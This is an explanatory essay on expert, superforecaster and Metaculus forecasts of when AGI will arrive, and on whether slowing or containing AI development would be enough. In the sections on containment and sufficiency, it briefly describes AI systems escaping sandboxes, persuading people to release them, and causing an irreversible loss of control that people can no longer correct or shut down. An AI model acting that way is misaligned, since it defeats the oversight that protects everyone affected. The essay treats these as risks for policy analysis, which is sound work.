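# Expert forecasts for the arrival of artificial general intelligence, and whether slowing or containing AI would be enough

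## What is being forecast, and what it would mean for a response to suffice

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most economically valuable non-physical work at least as well as skilled people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, found that forecasts of its arrival have moved over the past five years from the middle of the century towards the near term. Some heads of leading AI companies expect it within one to four years. Among people who take those dates seriously, some want companies or governments to slow AI development, some want to keep the most capable systems isolated, and others doubt that either would work in time. The practical questions are how likely AGI is to arrive early, meaning before 2031, and whether slowing or isolating AI would be enough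 if it did.

### How developers build these systems

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large web of simple calculating units. Training adjusts the strength of the connections between those units until the model does well on a huge number of examples. This takes a lot of compute, which means the chips, data centres and electricity used for AI, or sometimes the number of operations the chips perform. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the first stage of training, which uses the most compute, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

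Training produces a set of numbers, the model weights, and anyone with a copy can run the model. The weights of the best openly downloadable models total about one terabyte, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. That fits on a portable drive. Running a model is also far cheaper than training it, since a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. Deployment means putting the finished model to use, either externally for customers or internally for the developer's own staff.

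Algorithmic progress is the discovery of methods that reach the same capability with less compute. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a model needs 100,000 chips to train today, then in two years the same job could be done in the same time with about 11,000 chips at the low estimate, or about 28 at the high one.

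Recursive self-improvement is AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do that research faster. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thinks it has begun across the industry (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). The process won't necessarily keep accelerating. In the *AI Futures Model* (2025), a simulation of AI progress by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the outcome depends heavily on two rates: how quickly good research ideas become harder to find, and how quickly AI gets better at choosing and interpreting experiments. If the AI's judgement improves fast enough, each doubling of capability takes less time than the one before. If good ideas become harder to find too quickly for that improvement to compensate, progress slows until more compute arrives.

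### Five milestones

Forecasters rarely predict the same thing, so a date means little without its definition. The narrowest milestone is the superhuman AI researcher. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines it roughly as the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. Although this milestone covers only one occupation, at the highest human standard, it is important because recursive self-improvement could then proceed without people.

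AGI is much broader and requires less ability in any one field. Forecasters interpret the words "most" and "skilled" differently. The panel survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses one of the stricter definitions. AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as the human. The AI Futures Project has largely abandoned the term and forecasts narrower milestones instead.

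One of these is top-expert-dominating AI, which is better than the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Under the project's 2025 model, a system qualifies if it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare.

In the large surveys of AI researchers, respondents forecast when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive, defined as the point at which machines, without human help, can do every task better than people and at lower cost. This definition dates from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the first survey in the series. Taken literally, every task includes wiring a house and performing surgery. The only exceptions are tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. Respondents also forecast full automation of labour, when machines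 could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Occupations are made up of tasks, so this milestone should hardly differ from HLMI. Yet *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the median forecasts for the two were about seventy years apart in the 2023 survey. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, raises the same puzzle.

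This order ranks the definitions by breadth, which is only a rough guide to difficulty. A system could beat every expert at desk work and still fall short of HLMI because it lacked a good robot body. A superhuman AI researcher might come before AGI or after it. Specialists confuse these definitions too. Sarma and colleagues use an older survey's definition of HLMI, machines that can do most professions as well as a typical human, which is a far lower bar than doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

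### Capability, use and transformation

A system that meets one of these definitions could exist for months inside one company before anyone else uses it, and people could use it for years before it shows up in economic statistics. Sarma and colleagues therefore separate three events. First, a system with the capability exists, probably at the company that made it. Then firms and individuals build it into ordinary products and work. Finally, it begins to change productivity, jobs, security or international politics on a large scale.

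The gap between a technology's arrival and its economic effects can be long. American factories first adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across whole sectors. AI may well move faster, since a company can offer new software to the whole world at once, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. But a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

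The large surveys collect forecasts of capability. Grace and colleagues told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption" for both HLMI and full automation of labour, though they suspect that some respondents still considered adoption when answering about occupations. Sarma and colleagues make this mistake when they describe full automation as something that requires deployment. Capability is what matters for safety, because an AI that can automate AI research can do so entirely inside the company that built it. A government that waited for mass layoffs before acting would therefore be relying on the wrong signal.

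### How to read a forecast

A timeline is a forecast of when a milestone will arrive, and a useful one gives a probability for each year. The median is the year by which the forecaster gives the milestone a 50% chance of having arrived, and the quartiles are the years by which that chance is 25% and 75%. Newspapers tend to report only the median, which leaves out most of what a policymaker needs. As an example, two invented forecasters, Anna and Ben, make their predictions at the end of 2026.

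| Chance that AGI has arrived | By end of 2029 | By end of 2035 | By end of 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 30% | 50% | 65% |
| Ben | 2% | 50% | 97% |

Anna's and Ben's forecasts would both appear in a headline as "AGI by 2035". Anna thinks that AI will either reach AGI soon with present methods or run into an obstacle that could last for decades. Ben expects steady progress over about a decade. If a treaty takes three years to negotiate, Anna sees a 30% chance that it comes too late, and Ben sees a 2% chance.

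Real forecasts often look more like Anna's. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave the full automation of coding a 10% chance by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 90% chance by 2085. Lifland's expectations have since moved much earlier. The early side of such a forecast is always limited because the event cannot happen in the past, while the late side can extend almost indefinitely.

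A survey's median forecast may differ from the year the middle respondent gave. Grace and colleagues asked each researcher for three pairs of years and probabilities, fitted a smooth curve to each set, and averaged the curves. Their headline year is when the averaged curve crosses 50%.

Many forecasts are also conditional. In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with quartiles of 2039 and 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives an overall chance of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% some years after 2050. These estimates are rough because they combine the medians of two separate questions.

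Other conditions concern the world rather than the milestone. The HLMI question assumes that science continues "without major negative disruption". Lifland and colleagues assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown", so their forecast would not be wrong if the milestone came late because governments had slowed AI development.

### What slowing and containing AI are meant to do

A slowdown, which many people now call pacing, means deliberately making the most advanced AI improve more slowly than it otherwise would. Amodei says pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take long enough over each model to align it (get it to pursue what people intend), and outside evaluators would check that they had done so. A pause stops the most advanced AI from improving at all for a set time or until a condition is met.

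Some people who support slowing AI oppose pausing it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asks for speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement but calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", in part because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland and colleagues would prefer an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. Both approaches may require much the same tools, since Barnett argues that a government needs to monitor training whether it wants to slow AI, steer it or stop it.

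Containment restricts what a system can reach and affect without reducing its capabilities. Engineers usually do this by running the system in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with limited or no access to the internet and other machines. Barnett also uses the word for controlling a dangerous model once it exists anywhere in the world. Inspectors would have to monitor every cluster of chips able to run the model, however small, and no state could easily prove to another that it had deleted every copy. Barnett concludes that never training such a model would be far easier.

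Amodei says the main harms at stake are loss of control over AI systems, their misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. Extra time could help with all of these, but a sandbox mainly addresses loss of control. It does nothing for workers who have lost their jobs and little to stop authorized users who intend harm. The worst case is an irreversible loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct them or shut them down. To be enough, a slowdown or a sandbox must above all prevent that.

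### Four conditions

A response suffices if it meets all four of the following conditions. Failing one is enough to sink it.

1. It can be in force before the milestone. For recursive self-improvement the deadline is the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher, or of something close to it, which may come well before AGI. Sarma and colleagues warn that if the shortest forecasts are right, events may overtake much of the preparation they recommend.

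2. It really slows or holds the systems it covers. Suppose a law forbids any training run above a certain amount of compute. Algorithmic progress then steadily raises what a developer can build below the limit, so the government must keep lowering it. Barnett thinks that to restrain AI for more than a few months, governments would probably have to restrict some AI research as well. With a sandbox, the test is whether the system can get out, or can persuade somebody to let it out.

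3. It reaches everyone who could get there. A company or country that slows down alone may simply hand the lead to a rival. The AI Futures Project puts the catch-up time, which is how long a rival would need to reach the leader's capability if the leader stopped, at about a year. Theft could shorten it. This condition pulls against the need for speed: a single company can restrain itself tomorrow, while an agreement that binds its rivals abroad may take years.

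4. The time or isolation gained is enough to make the systems safe. Amodei's own test for any slowdown is "what would you do with the extra time?", and Amodei believes that a year or two of good alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, answers that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China.

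*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) formalizes that last disagreement. Suppose a regulator promises both a ceiling on the catastrophe hazard and a limit on how long the rules may delay development. The hazard is the chance per month of an irreversible loss of control, given that it has not happened yet. A tight ceiling requires a minimum stock of safety knowledge, which researchers must build up before the deadline, so the regulator can keep both promises only if safety research is productive enough. In that case, a short delay makes development much safer. Otherwise, the regulator must raise the ceiling or extend the deadline. The regulator must write the rules before finding out which case holds.

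## Surveys of AI researchers

AI researchers have been polling one another about human-level machines since the early 1970s. At a 2006 conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, about four in five voters said machines would take more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence or would never do it. Müller and Bostrom (2016) published that vote in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, along with their own, more careful survey from 2012 and 2013. They wrote to four groups: people who had attended a conference on the philosophy of AI, people who had attended two conferences on AGI, members of a Greek AI association, and the hundred most cited authors in the field. About 31%, or 170 people, replied.

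The questionnaire described a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that such a machine would exist. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. About one person in six answered "never" for the 90% mark. The published medians leave those people out, so the 90% median for all respondents is probably later than 2075.

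Participants in the AGI conferences supplied 72 of the 170 replies, and their median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2040. Only 29 replies came from the list of most-cited authors, whose median was 2050. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) objects that people who specialise in AGI may be predisposed to think it is near.

The best-known series of surveys began in 2016. Its organisers, led by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, write to everyone they can find who recently published at leading AI conferences, rather than picking groups of experts. The questions have hardly changed, so the dates below can be compared with one another, but not with Müller and Bostrom's, whose milestone was much easier to reach.

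| Survey year | Replies (response rate) | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 (21%) | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 (17%) | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | 2047 | 2116 |

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a separate survey conducted in 2019, also reported a date of 2060, for a somewhat looser milestone. The HLMI date therefore hardly changed for six years, then moved thirteen years earlier in little more than one, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. The 2023 survey also sampled from six publication venues instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the original two held much the same opinions as everyone else. The journal version of the 2023 results came out in October 2025, so they can look more recent than they are.

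### From thousands of answers to one date

The 2047 date in the 2023 survey is the year in which the average of all the respondents' fitted curves reaches 50%. It could be 2047 even if hardly any respondents gave that year, and both the fitting and the averaging involve choices.

Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each respondent's three points. These curves have only two adjustable numbers, so they usually can't pass through all three points. Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the data in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and found some bad fits, including one that turned a respondent's 90% into 99.98%. However, replacing the gamma distributions with curves that pass through all three points barely changed the overall result.

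The choice of average matters much more. Suppose five researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2035 at 1%, 2%, 5%, 40% and 80%. The mean is about 26% and the median is 5%. Grace and colleagues use the mean, which gives a confident minority a lot of influence over the combined forecast for the early years. Adamczewski prefers the median but has very low confidence that it is an improvement. The right choice depends on whether the people who expect HLMI soon know something the others don't, which can't be determined from the survey.

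The published HLMI curve reaches 10% in 2027 and 20% in 2031. Adamczewski's preferred curve, which uses medians and pools the HLMI answers with those on full automation, doesn't reach 20% until 2048. Since any machine that met the HLMI definition would also be AGI, people who give HLMI a 20% chance by 2031 should give AGI at least the same chance.

### "By what year?" and "How likely by then?"

Half of the respondents received probabilities and filled in the years. The other half received years and filled in the probabilities. If people had settled views, the two halves would describe roughly the same curve. Adamczewski's tables of the unprocessed answers give these medians:

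| What respondents had to fill in (2023) | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | not asked | 10% |

Respondents asked to name the year when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would have a 50% chance of existing put it twenty years away. Those asked instead for the chance of HLMI within fixed numbers of years said 30% within twenty years and 50% within forty. After curve fitting, the 50% point is 17 years away for the first group and 34 for the second. Respondents given fixed years also gave later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

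The reason for this is a matter of guesswork. Asking when the chance will reach 90% may suggest that HLMI is coming and only the date is in doubt, while asking for the chance within ten years lets a sceptic answer zero. Neither wording is neutral, and the published 2047 date combines answers to both. A government planning for the next few years needs an answer to the second question. In 2023, the typical researcher asked that question gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2033. The other half of the sample, who were asked for dates, typically put the 10% chance at 2028.

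### The seventy-year gap

Forecasts for HLMI and full automation of labour were more than sixty years apart in all three surveys, although the two milestones should nearly coincide. The organisers randomly assigned respondents to one question or the other, so the two groups should not differ much.

The unprocessed medians for a 50% chance, 20 years for HLMI and 70 years for full automation, are already 50 years apart, so curve fitting does not explain the gap. A difference in assumptions could explain some of it, because only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. But the median chance of HLMI within 40 years was 50%, and the median chance of full automation within 50 years was 10%. For the missing assumption alone to explain this, the typical respondent would have to think a disaster that stops progress is at least 80% likely.

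The preceding questions probably matter more. Before forecasting full automation, respondents estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will naturally give a later date for all jobs. The HLMI question did not include this exercise, and "every task" is abstract enough that respondents may picture mostly the tasks a computer could plausibly do. The word "occupation" may also make respondents think of licences, employers and customers, despite the instruction to ignore adoption.

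Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause. Whatever it is, a researcher whose answer can shift by half a century depending on the wording doesn't have a firm forecast. Adamczewski suggests that purists might call expert opinion on the subject "undefined or unstable".

The 2047 date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has had far more attention than the 2116 date for full automation. Adamczewski checked twenty papers that cited the 2023 results and found seven that reported either date. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. Readers who have seen 2047 cited as the experts' forecast have probably not seen the 2116 date, or the same survey's estimate of a 10% chance of full automation by 2037.

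### Doubts about present methods

More recent surveys have mostly avoided dates. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, March 2026) analysed 4,260 replies collected in June and July 2024 from people who had posted AI papers online. About 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and the rest took neither side. The questionnaire didn't define AGI, and respondents who called it inevitable could have expected it in 2028 or 2200.

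The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed its community for a report on the future of the field. The survey had 475 respondents, of whom about a fifth were students and two thirds worked mainly in academia (AAAI 2025). O'Donovan and colleagues report that 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

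Sceptics of short timelines often cite that figure, but the question was about a method and didn't mention a date. Two respondents might both answer "very unlikely" because AI systems can't yet learn continuously from experience, even if one expects somebody to fix that by 2029 and the other expects the fix to take fifty years. Companies are also constantly looking for new methods, increasingly with AI's help, as well as scaling up what they had in 2024. And respondents had to decide for themselves what counted as a current approach. The result is decent evidence against any forecast that relies on larger training runs alone, but it doesn't show how long the missing ideas will take.

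### Faster or slower, and how dangerous

In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. They told respondents to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so nobody had to worry that slowing down would give a rival the lead. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports that about 35% of the 675 who answered preferred slower progress, including 5% who chose "much slower". Another 27% preferred the current speed, and 38% preferred faster progress.

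Support for slowing or stopping frontier AI development may now be the majority view among AI researchers. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the researchers questioned favoured it. The result is only loosely comparable with 2023, when the question was which speed of development would make respondents hopeful rather than what should be done. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers who consider AGI inevitable were much more likely than others to want AI developed as quickly as possible, although they were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their chief worry.

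The median respondent in 2023 gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of HLMI would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", and 38% of respondents gave it at least a 10% chance. Of the 68% who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, nearly half still gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of 5% or more.

Grace and colleagues also asked directly about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. They used three versions of the question, and the median answer to each was 5% or 10%. One version named human inability to control future AI as the cause. About 51% of those who received it gave a probability of at least 10%, compared with 47% for the version that allowed any cause. The narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

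In a survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, only 3% of researchers named existential risk when asked for the one thing that most worried them. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11%. O'Donovan and colleagues take this as a corrective to the attention that extinction gets in the media and in policy. But a person can think that AI has a 5% chance of ending in catastrophe and still worry most about disinformation, which is already here, so a count of top worries is weak evidence of how probable researchers think a disaster is.

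The effect of any slowdown depends partly on how fast AI would advance after HLMI, and researchers surveyed in 2023 gave mixed answers about this. Grace and colleagues described an "intelligence explosion", in which AI does nearly all research and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent thought the argument for it had about an even chance of being broadly correct. But the median estimate of the chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions was 10% within two years of HLMI and 60% within thirty. In a smaller interview study, *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), all but two participants were comfortable discussing such an explosion as a natural consequence of automating AI research, though they differed widely on when it would happen and how quickly.

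### Who answers, and what they know

Some researchers distrust the AI Impacts surveys altogether. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports complaints about how the questions were framed and about funding from organisations that promote effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in the risk of AI catastrophe. If researchers who worry about AI were more likely to respond, the results would overstate how worried researchers are overall.

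AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers most of this fairly well. The 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and offered payment, and 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few people can have quit over the questions on extinction. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else. The one clear bias affecting the dates runs in the opposite direction. People who took their first degree in Asia responded less often and expected HLMI sooner, so a representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date.

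A 15% response rate still leaves plenty of room for error, but the main rival survey, by O'Donovan and colleagues, had a lower one. They report a rate of 7.6%, which matches the share of invited people who started the survey. The replies they analysed come to about 4% of the invitations.

Knowing how to build AI may not help much in predicting it. Only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human machines would arrive. This eases concerns about bias, because enthusiasts did not dominate the sample, but it also means that most of the "expert forecasts" came from people who had not studied the question. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) took about fifteen minutes and asked only for "current best guesses". Sarma and colleagues add that nobody can have a track record on AGI, so there is no way to check whose guesses deserve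 more weight.

Averaging thousands of guesses helps only when the errors are independent and cancel out. The thirteen-year jump in forecasts after ChatGPT suggests that many researchers had been wrong in the same direction and then corrected themselves together. Their forecasts may need further correction. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that AI experts still expected slower progress over the past eighteen months than actually occurred.

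The age of these surveys is a serious weakness. The 2047 forecast dates from October 2023 and was thirteen years earlier than the previous year's forecast. Researchers surveyed today would very likely name an even earlier year. AI Impacts ran a fourth edition in 2024, but in October 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon". Repeatedly polling a standing group, as the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel does, is a better way to track changes in opinion.

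## Forecasting panels, superforecasters and prediction platforms

A standing panel questions the same people repeatedly, so when its forecasts change, people have changed their minds. Panels and prediction platforms also try to fix other weaknesses of the researcher surveys. Some ask for written reasons, some reward accuracy, and some recruit people for their forecasting skill instead of their knowledge of AI. The best-known skilled forecasters are the superforecasters, who earned the name by accurately predicting short-run, mostly geopolitical events in the Good Judgment Project's tournaments.

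### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in the summer of 2025 and plans to run it for three years. Every month it surveys computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in the AI industry, along with about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), its founding report, covers 339 experts, and the participants' written reasons total 1.7 million words. About half of the variation in the forecasts comes from disagreement between experts, so the median expert forecast is the midpoint of a very divided group.

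In 2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute asked its panel how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of past technologies. The scale has ten levels, with credit cards at 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most people's answers changed by less than a point.

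The AGI question came in Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The AI must be commercially available, as well as outperform 90th-percentile professionals within the cost limit described earlier. A model that met the performance standard but was used only by its developer would not count, even though recursive self-improvement could begin with such a model.

Panellists forecast when most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The Forecasting Research Institute needs some way to settle the question, and nobody can test an AI in every occupation. But a majority might take years to form, so the forecast date is probably somewhat later than when panellists expect the AI to arrive. The median superforecaster and the median expert both gave an 80% chance that a majority will agree before 2100. If that happens, the superforecasters' median year is 2047 and the experts' is 2050.

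In an earlier question, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists what share of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI's development. It then wrongly presented the average answer, 23%, as the probability that experts gave to rapid progress. A panellist who was sure that progress would be moderate, but thought 23% of the panel would overrate it, would have answered 23% while giving rapid progress no chance. After readers objected, the institute corrected its report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*. It avoided the mistake in the Wave 8 question by asking for the probability of a majority.

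### Converting the conditional dates

Both dates assume that a majority will agree before 2100. Multiplying the experts' conditional chances by 0.8, as before, gives overall chances of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. On a straight line between the 2050 and 2065 figures, the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. For superforecasters, the same multiplication gives an overall chance of 40% by 2047.

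This arithmetic is exact for one person, but the published figures are medians, and the expert in the middle on one question may not be in the middle on the other. Three invented experts show the problem:

| | Chance before 2100 | Chance by 2039, if before 2100 | Overall chance by 2039 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 95% | 60% | 57% |
| Dev | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| Erin | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Median | 80% | 25% | 12.5% |

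Multiplying the two medians gives 20%, while the median of the experts' overall chances is 12.5%. With other answers, multiplying the medians could give too low a figure instead. Multiplying each person's two answers first and then taking the median avoids this error.

Even allowing for this, the probability the typical expert gives to such a majority before 2031 should be well under 20%, since it is only roughly 20% for 2039. The same expert could give a much higher probability to AGI in the ordinary sense, because AI could do most desk work as well as skilled people without beating the top tenth in every profession.

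The next two waves had no further questions about AGI dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers Wave 10, which was about AI's benefits. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers Wave 9, which was about AI's risks and included some questions relevant to slowing AI down. The median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2028, and a 50% chance by 2030. Such a restriction would be a fairly modest step, and it wouldn't stop a company from using the model internally.

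Wave 9 participants also estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert estimate for 2050 was 1% if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and 5% if it progresses rapidly. Forecasters explained that rapid progress leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. This is some support for slowing down, but the scenarios also differ in how capable AI is in 2030. In the slow one it is still only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans.

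### A forecast nearly met during the survey

One question in Wave 8, about AI models' time horizons, could be resolved much sooner. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, defines a model's time horizon as the length of the software tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a human expert. When the survey opened, the longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This exceeded the public's median forecast and was about 90% of the experts', with more than seven months of the year left.

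One surprise doesn't prove that the panel's AGI dates are too late, but its longer-range forecasts also look too slow. The median expert gave a 50% chance of an eight-hour time horizon by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. The experts allowed at least three years to go from 3.4 hours to eight, which is about one and a quarter doublings, although METR's record had doubled while they were filling in the survey. People who underestimate how quickly AI masters long tasks will probably also predict too late a date for AI that can do whole jobs.

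### The 2022 tournament

The superforecasters in Wave 8 expected both milestones sooner than the experts did, although four years earlier superforecasters had been much more sceptical than experts. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute describe the AI forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked in teams for four months of 2022 to predict threats to humanity. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Forecasting closed on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

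One question was when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Another concerned an "advanced AI" that could pass four tests. It had to go undetected in a two-hour conversation with judges trying to identify the AI, answer questions across many fields, solve programming problems typical of job interviews, and learn an old Atari game within 100 hours of play.

| Group | Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median year for advanced AI |
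|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 75% | 2060 |
| All experts | 3% | 45.5% | 85% | 2046 |
| Domain experts | 9% | 46% | 87% | 2046 |

The groups were small. About thirty superforecasters answered the Bostrom question, and only five domain experts did.

A follow-up survey over the next few months asked for the chance of AGI by 2070. It defined AGI more strictly, as cheap AI that fully replaces human labour or changes the world just as profoundly. Superforecasters put the chance at 13% and experts at 25%. The superforecasters' figure was lower than the chance they had given of Bostrom affirming AGI by 2050. Many more people answered this time, without rewards or discussion, but the stricter definition probably explains much of the drop. Skilled forecasters seem to be as sensitive to wording as AI researchers are.

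The participants' written reasons help explain why they disagreed. Nearly everyone accepted that AI had improved quickly. One team thought the main difference was "projecting from very recent trends compared to taking the long view", and the long view included 75 years of failed optimistic predictions. Other participants doubted that deep learning, the method behind today's models, could produce AGI without a fundamental breakthrough. So far the recent trends have been the better guide. 80,000 Hours notes that the superforecasters' predictions about growth in training compute have already proved wrong, and Todd found that superforecasters were among those who most underestimated AI progress over the past eighteen months.

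Superforecasters' general skill gives little reason to prefer their later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate overall. Superforecasters also disagree widely among themselves. In January 2023, Samotsvety, a team of superforecasters who had followed AI much more closely than those in the tournament, gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030, while the tournament's superforecasters gave it 1%. ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts, and the definitions of AGI differed, but neither fact easily explains such a large gap. Samotsvety's members probably knew more about AI, but they had also chosen to study it, perhaps because they already thought it would matter.

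### Metaculus

Metaculus is an online platform where anyone can make forecasts. It combines participants' predictions into one and scores each participant on accuracy, which gives them a reason to update their forecasts as news arrives. About 1,900 people have answered the Metaculus question *When will the first general AI system be devised*, and in early December 2026 their median was 15 April 2030.

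Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* reproduces the criteria. A single system must pass a two-hour test much like the tournament's, with images and audio as well as text. It must average at least 90% on a large collection of exam questions and solve programming problems on the first attempt. It must also be able to control a robot that assembles a detailed model Ferrari from written instructions.

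80,000 Hours considers this definition both too strict and too loose. A system could do nearly all remote work and still fail because robots are clumsy, or it could pass every test and still be unable to carry out a long project or have a new scientific idea. 80,000 Hours also treats the tournament's "advanced AI" as the same milestone, but the two are not quite the same. The tournament had the Atari game in place of the robot, which should have made its milestone easier to reach. Yet on the day the tournament closed, its superforecasters' median was 2060, 20 years later than the Metaculus median of 2040.

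In 2020 the Metaculus median was about fifty years away. It has since come much closer, though not steadily:

| When people were forecasting | First quartile | Median | Third quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | October 2026 | April 2030 | April 2038 |
| Late October 2025 | October 2028 | June 2033 | June 2045 |
| June 2026 | March 2029 | February 2033 | June 2041 |
| Late October 2026 | March 2028 | November 2030 | October 2036 |

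The Metaculus median forecast of February 2025 and the latest one give dates eleven days apart. In between, forecasters moved the median more than three years later and then back again. Well-known individual forecasters followed a similar course. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) shows that most of them moved their forecasts later during 2025, while everyone who updated between January and April 2026 chose an earlier date. The Metaculus median took longer to move back. It was still in 2033 on the platform's June 2026 listing and had reached 2030 on the late October listing.

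A median of April 2030 means that Metaculus forecasters see a better than even chance of their milestone before 2031, while the LEAP experts put the chance of theirs at well under 20%. Much of the gap must come from the definitions, because the Metaculus milestone doesn't require a system to do any job, while LEAP's requires it to outperform excellent professionals in every job and a majority of the panel to agree that it does. People who answer AI questions on Metaculus also seem to be unusually interested in AI. In addition, LEAP's answers date from before the summer, when the Metaculus median was also much later.

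### Why nobody can check these forecasts yet

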